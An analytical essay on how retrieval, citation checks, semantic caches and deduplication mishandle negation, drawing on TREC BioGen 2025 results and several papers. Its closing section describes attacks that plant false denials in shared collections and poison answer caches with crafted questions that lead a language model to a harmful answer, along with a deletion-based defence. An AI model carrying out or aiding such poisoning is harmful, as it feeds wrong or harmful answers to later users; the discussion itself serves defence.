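One way to catch an answer that accurately reports the wrong document is to search separately for evidence against the answer. The BioGen track of TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems, tested this in 2025. Systems received 194 sentences from answers to 40 health questions. For each sentence, they had to find up to three supporting and three contradicting abstracts among 26.8 million from PubMed, a database of medical research (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*).

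Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, describe GE HealthCare's entry. They developed it on SciFact, a collection of 5,183 abstracts, using 124 claims with supporting evidence and 64 with contradicting evidence. Their final system retrieved 1,000 candidates with BM25 and kept only sentences that matched one of 23 patterns, such as "no evidence of" or "absence of". The patterns come from NegEx, a set of rules for finding negated diagnoses in hospital records. An NLI model then checked the remaining sentences for contradictions.

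The table gives the mean reciprocal rank for five versions. This measure is 1 if the first result is always correct.

| Version | Supporting evidence | Contradicting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| BM25 and embeddings | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| Embeddings, 25 negated queries, scoring formula | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Embeddings, negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| BM25, negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

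In their abstract, Sahoo and colleagues contrast the scores of 0.023 and 0.750 and blame the gap on embeddings that can't distinguish negation. Their other results contradict this explanation. With the same kind of filter, embeddings did slightly better than BM25 at finding contradictions, and without a filter, adding embeddings to BM25 more than tripled the score.

Later in the paper, they blame the scoring formula instead, and their worked example supports this. The claim is that a protein called ALDH1 is associated with better breast cancer outcomes, and the abstract links it to a poor prognosis. The NLI model gave a contradiction probability of 0.99 in one direction but an entailment probability of 1.00 in the other. The formula averaged the two directions, subtracted half the entailment and added a small bonus for a negation cue:

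0.50 − 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.017 ≈ 0.267

A clear contradiction thus got a low score. The final system would probably discard the abstract for a different reason, because it filters for phrases like "no evidence of" and the contradiction here lies in "poor" versus "better".

The NLI model's input mattered as much as the filter. Giving the model whole abstracts instead of single sentences lowered the final system's score for contradictions from 0.750 to 0.156.

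The paper's reference list consists of placeholder entries, so its claims are worth checking elsewhere. The conference version, *Contradiction-Aware Grounded QA System for TREC 2025 BioGen* by Sahoo, Gagan N. and colleagues, has proper citations and the same development results. The official results were much weaker. Experts judged 244 abstracts for ten of the questions, using one entry per team. For contradicting evidence, the GE HealthCare entry had a precision of 5.0% and found at least one correct abstract for 6.7% of the sentences. The organisers' baseline, a keyword search followed by an NLI model without negation rules, did best, with 8.3% and 10%. Sahoo and colleagues write that theirs was one of only three entries to find any contradicting evidence, but their table shows five.

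The difference from the baseline is small. With ten questions, the gap between 6.7% and 10% is a third of one question's score. In an automatic evaluation of all entries, which used a language model's labels as the answer key, GE HealthCare came second among the teams and ahead of the baseline. The scores also understate what the systems could do, because a sentence counts as a failure even if no abstract contradicts it. Many may have been uncontroversial, since they came from expert-curated answers.

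The larger collection probably explains part of the drop from the development results. A thousand candidates are 19% of SciFact but 0.004% of the PubMed collection.

Another team, uniud, submitted keyword and embedding versions of its system. In the automatic evaluation without reranking, the embedding version had a higher F1 than the keyword version on contradictions (5.1% vs. 1.9%) but a lower F1 on supporting evidence (19.8% vs. 39.1%). BioGen therefore gives little reason to think that keyword search is better at finding contradictions, but the development results support using a separate step that looks for them sentence by sentence.

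### Checks that miss contradictions

BioGen's other task was to write answers with citations. In the evaluation reported by Gupta and colleagues, experts and an automatic check based on the language model Llama 3.3 both assessed 17 of the entries. On average, the experts classified 3.3% of the citations as contradicting the sentences they were supposed to support, while the automatic check classified 1.2% that way. The experts' figure was higher for 15 of the 17 entries.

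These percentages suggest that an automatic check misses many contradictions that experts notice. For an early GE HealthCare entry, the automatic check found none and the experts found 1.3%. However, the percentages don't show whether the experts and the model flagged the same citations, and a contradiction doesn't have to involve negation.

A low rate isn't always a good sign either, because a system can score well on this measure by never retrieving a study that disagrees. The team's final entry also scored zero on the automatic check, and Sahoo and colleagues explain that they had no time to include their search for contradictions. The reader therefore received only documents chosen to support the answer.

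### Reusing stored answers

Some chatbots save money with a semantic cache, which stores each question with its answer. If a new question's embedding is similar enough to a stored one, the cache returns the stored answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similarity Is Not Validity* that this answer goes directly to the user, whereas in ordinary RAG a language model still processes the retrieved text. Someone who asks which medicines are not safe in pregnancy could therefore receive the stored list of those that are, and a language model would have no chance to catch the error.

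Zhang and colleagues call a match valid if the stored answer fully satisfies the new question. For example, suppose the stored question is "Is this drug safe in pregnancy?" and the new question is "Is this drug unsafe in pregnancy?" The stored answer "It can harm the fetus" can safely be reused because it answers both questions, but a plain "No" would be wrong for the new one.

*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) measured errors at several cosine thresholds, using chatbot prompts and search queries.

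| Threshold | Chatbot prompts: cache hits | Errors | Search queries: cache hits | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

A stricter threshold prevents errors mainly by making the cache return fewer matches, including valid ones. This also happened in *TweakLLM* (2025), which used pairs of questions from Quora. At a threshold of 0.70, about 10% of the matches were wrong. With a threshold of 0.97 and an added reranking model, 3% were wrong, but the cache found only a fifth of the valid matches.

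An article on InfoQ, a site for software developers, describes a bank's cache and a test of seven embedding models on 1,000 queries, consisting of ten rewordings each of 100 questions. With two of the models, the cache returned a wrong answer for 99% of the queries at a similarity threshold of 0.7. The figures imply that only the first query went to the language model and that the cache reused the answer for the other 999. That answer was right for only nine of them, presumably the other rewordings of the same question. Such a threshold is useless for models that give almost every pair a high cosine similarity. Tacheny found such high similarities with a model from the same family as one of these two.

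The developers then tuned the thresholds, preloaded the cache with the 100 standard questions and 300 similar but different ones, and kept vague or misspelled queries out of it. The best model's errors fell to 3.8% of all queries, or about 4.9% of the answers from the cache. In one remaining error, the system answered "How do I buy stocks after hours?" with general advice on buying stocks. Like "only" or "except", "after hours" is a short restriction that changes the answer.

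None of these three sources reports a separate error rate for negated questions. That rate is probably higher than average, because Ralev and colleagues found that after ordinary retrieval training, negated sentences scored nearly as high as genuine matches. A token-level verifier could check each match before reuse. A simpler precaution is to reject a match whenever the two questions contain different negation words or quantifiers. This will reject some good matches, but each of those rejections adds only one call to the language model.

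### Duplicates and rules

Deduplication, which removes near-identical texts from a collection, can do more lasting damage than a bad ranking because no reranker or reader can recover a deleted text. Suppose two paragraphs have 80 distinct words each and share 76 of them. Their word overlap is 76/84, or 0.90, and their embeddings are probably close too. If the only important difference is that one contains "except", the program may delete the paragraph that some users need. The same can happen when a system removes duplicates from the search results before passing them to the reader.

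In company policies, "all" and "only" are easy to confuse because they relate the same two sets in opposite directions. Let M be the managers, T the trainee managers and R the people who may approve refunds.

| Rule | Meaning | May a manager approve? | May a cashier approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All managers may approve refunds | M ⊆ R | Yes | Not settled |
| Only managers may approve refunds | R ⊆ M | Not settled | No |
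| All managers except trainees may approve refunds | M \ T ⊆ R | Yes, unless a trainee | Not settled |

All three rules match a question about who can approve refunds. If deduplication merges the "all" and "only" rules, the system loses either a permission or a prohibition.

An exception can also appear separately from its rule. A handbook may state on page 2 that all staff can work from home and on page 9 that warehouse staff must work on site. The second rule contains no "except" and doesn't mention working from home, so a search may return only the first. The language model then gives a warehouse worker the wrong answer, even though the handbook is correct. Storing each rule together with its exceptions would avoid this.

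No one seems to have measured how often negation causes errors in deduplication and policy lookup, so these risks are inferred from the effects of one-word edits. The closest evidence from a working system comes from Frias, who examined a safety check that accepted all 56 rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed.

### Errors that someone can provoke

Search errors are easier to exploit when they are predictable than when they are random. If a search reliably ranks a denial about as high as the original claim, anyone who can add text to the collection can place a false denial beside the right source in the results. Enough false denials could push the right source out of the results, and deduplication might delete it as a near-duplicate. The risk is greatest in collections that many people can add to, such as forums, product reviews and shared company folders.

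It is unknown how often planted text would change a RAG system's answers. Leung and colleagues left deliberate manipulation out of their classification. Abrishamchian and colleagues added denials to search collections, but measured rankings rather than answers. They found that embedding models often retrieve both a claim and its denial, so planted text could reach the reader model, which might still reject it.

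There is direct evidence of a related risk in answer caches. Zhang and colleagues studied attacks in which someone submits a reworded version of a common question with extra content that leads the language model to give a harmful answer. The cache stores that answer and later returns it to people who ask the ordinary question. Their defence deletes parts of the stored question k and measures how much closer the remaining text s comes to the new question q:

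gain = maxₛ cos(s, q) − cos(k, q)

A positive gain suggests that the stored question contains something the new one doesn't. A second check tests whether the deleted text influenced the stored answer. The defence blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of the poisoned entries at a setting that wrongly rejected 5% of harmless matches. It cut the success rate of the hardest type of attack from 30.0% to 0.6%.

This defence is poorly suited to reversed questions. It only tries continuous stretches of the stored question, so it can't remove a "not" from the middle and keep the words on both sides. If the "not" is in the new question instead, no deletion from the stored question will expose the difference.

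Other protections work without detecting negation. A system can restrict who may add documents, give more weight to trusted sources, and limit how many results come from one contributor. It can also keep separate caches for separate users, so that one person's question can't determine another person's answer.
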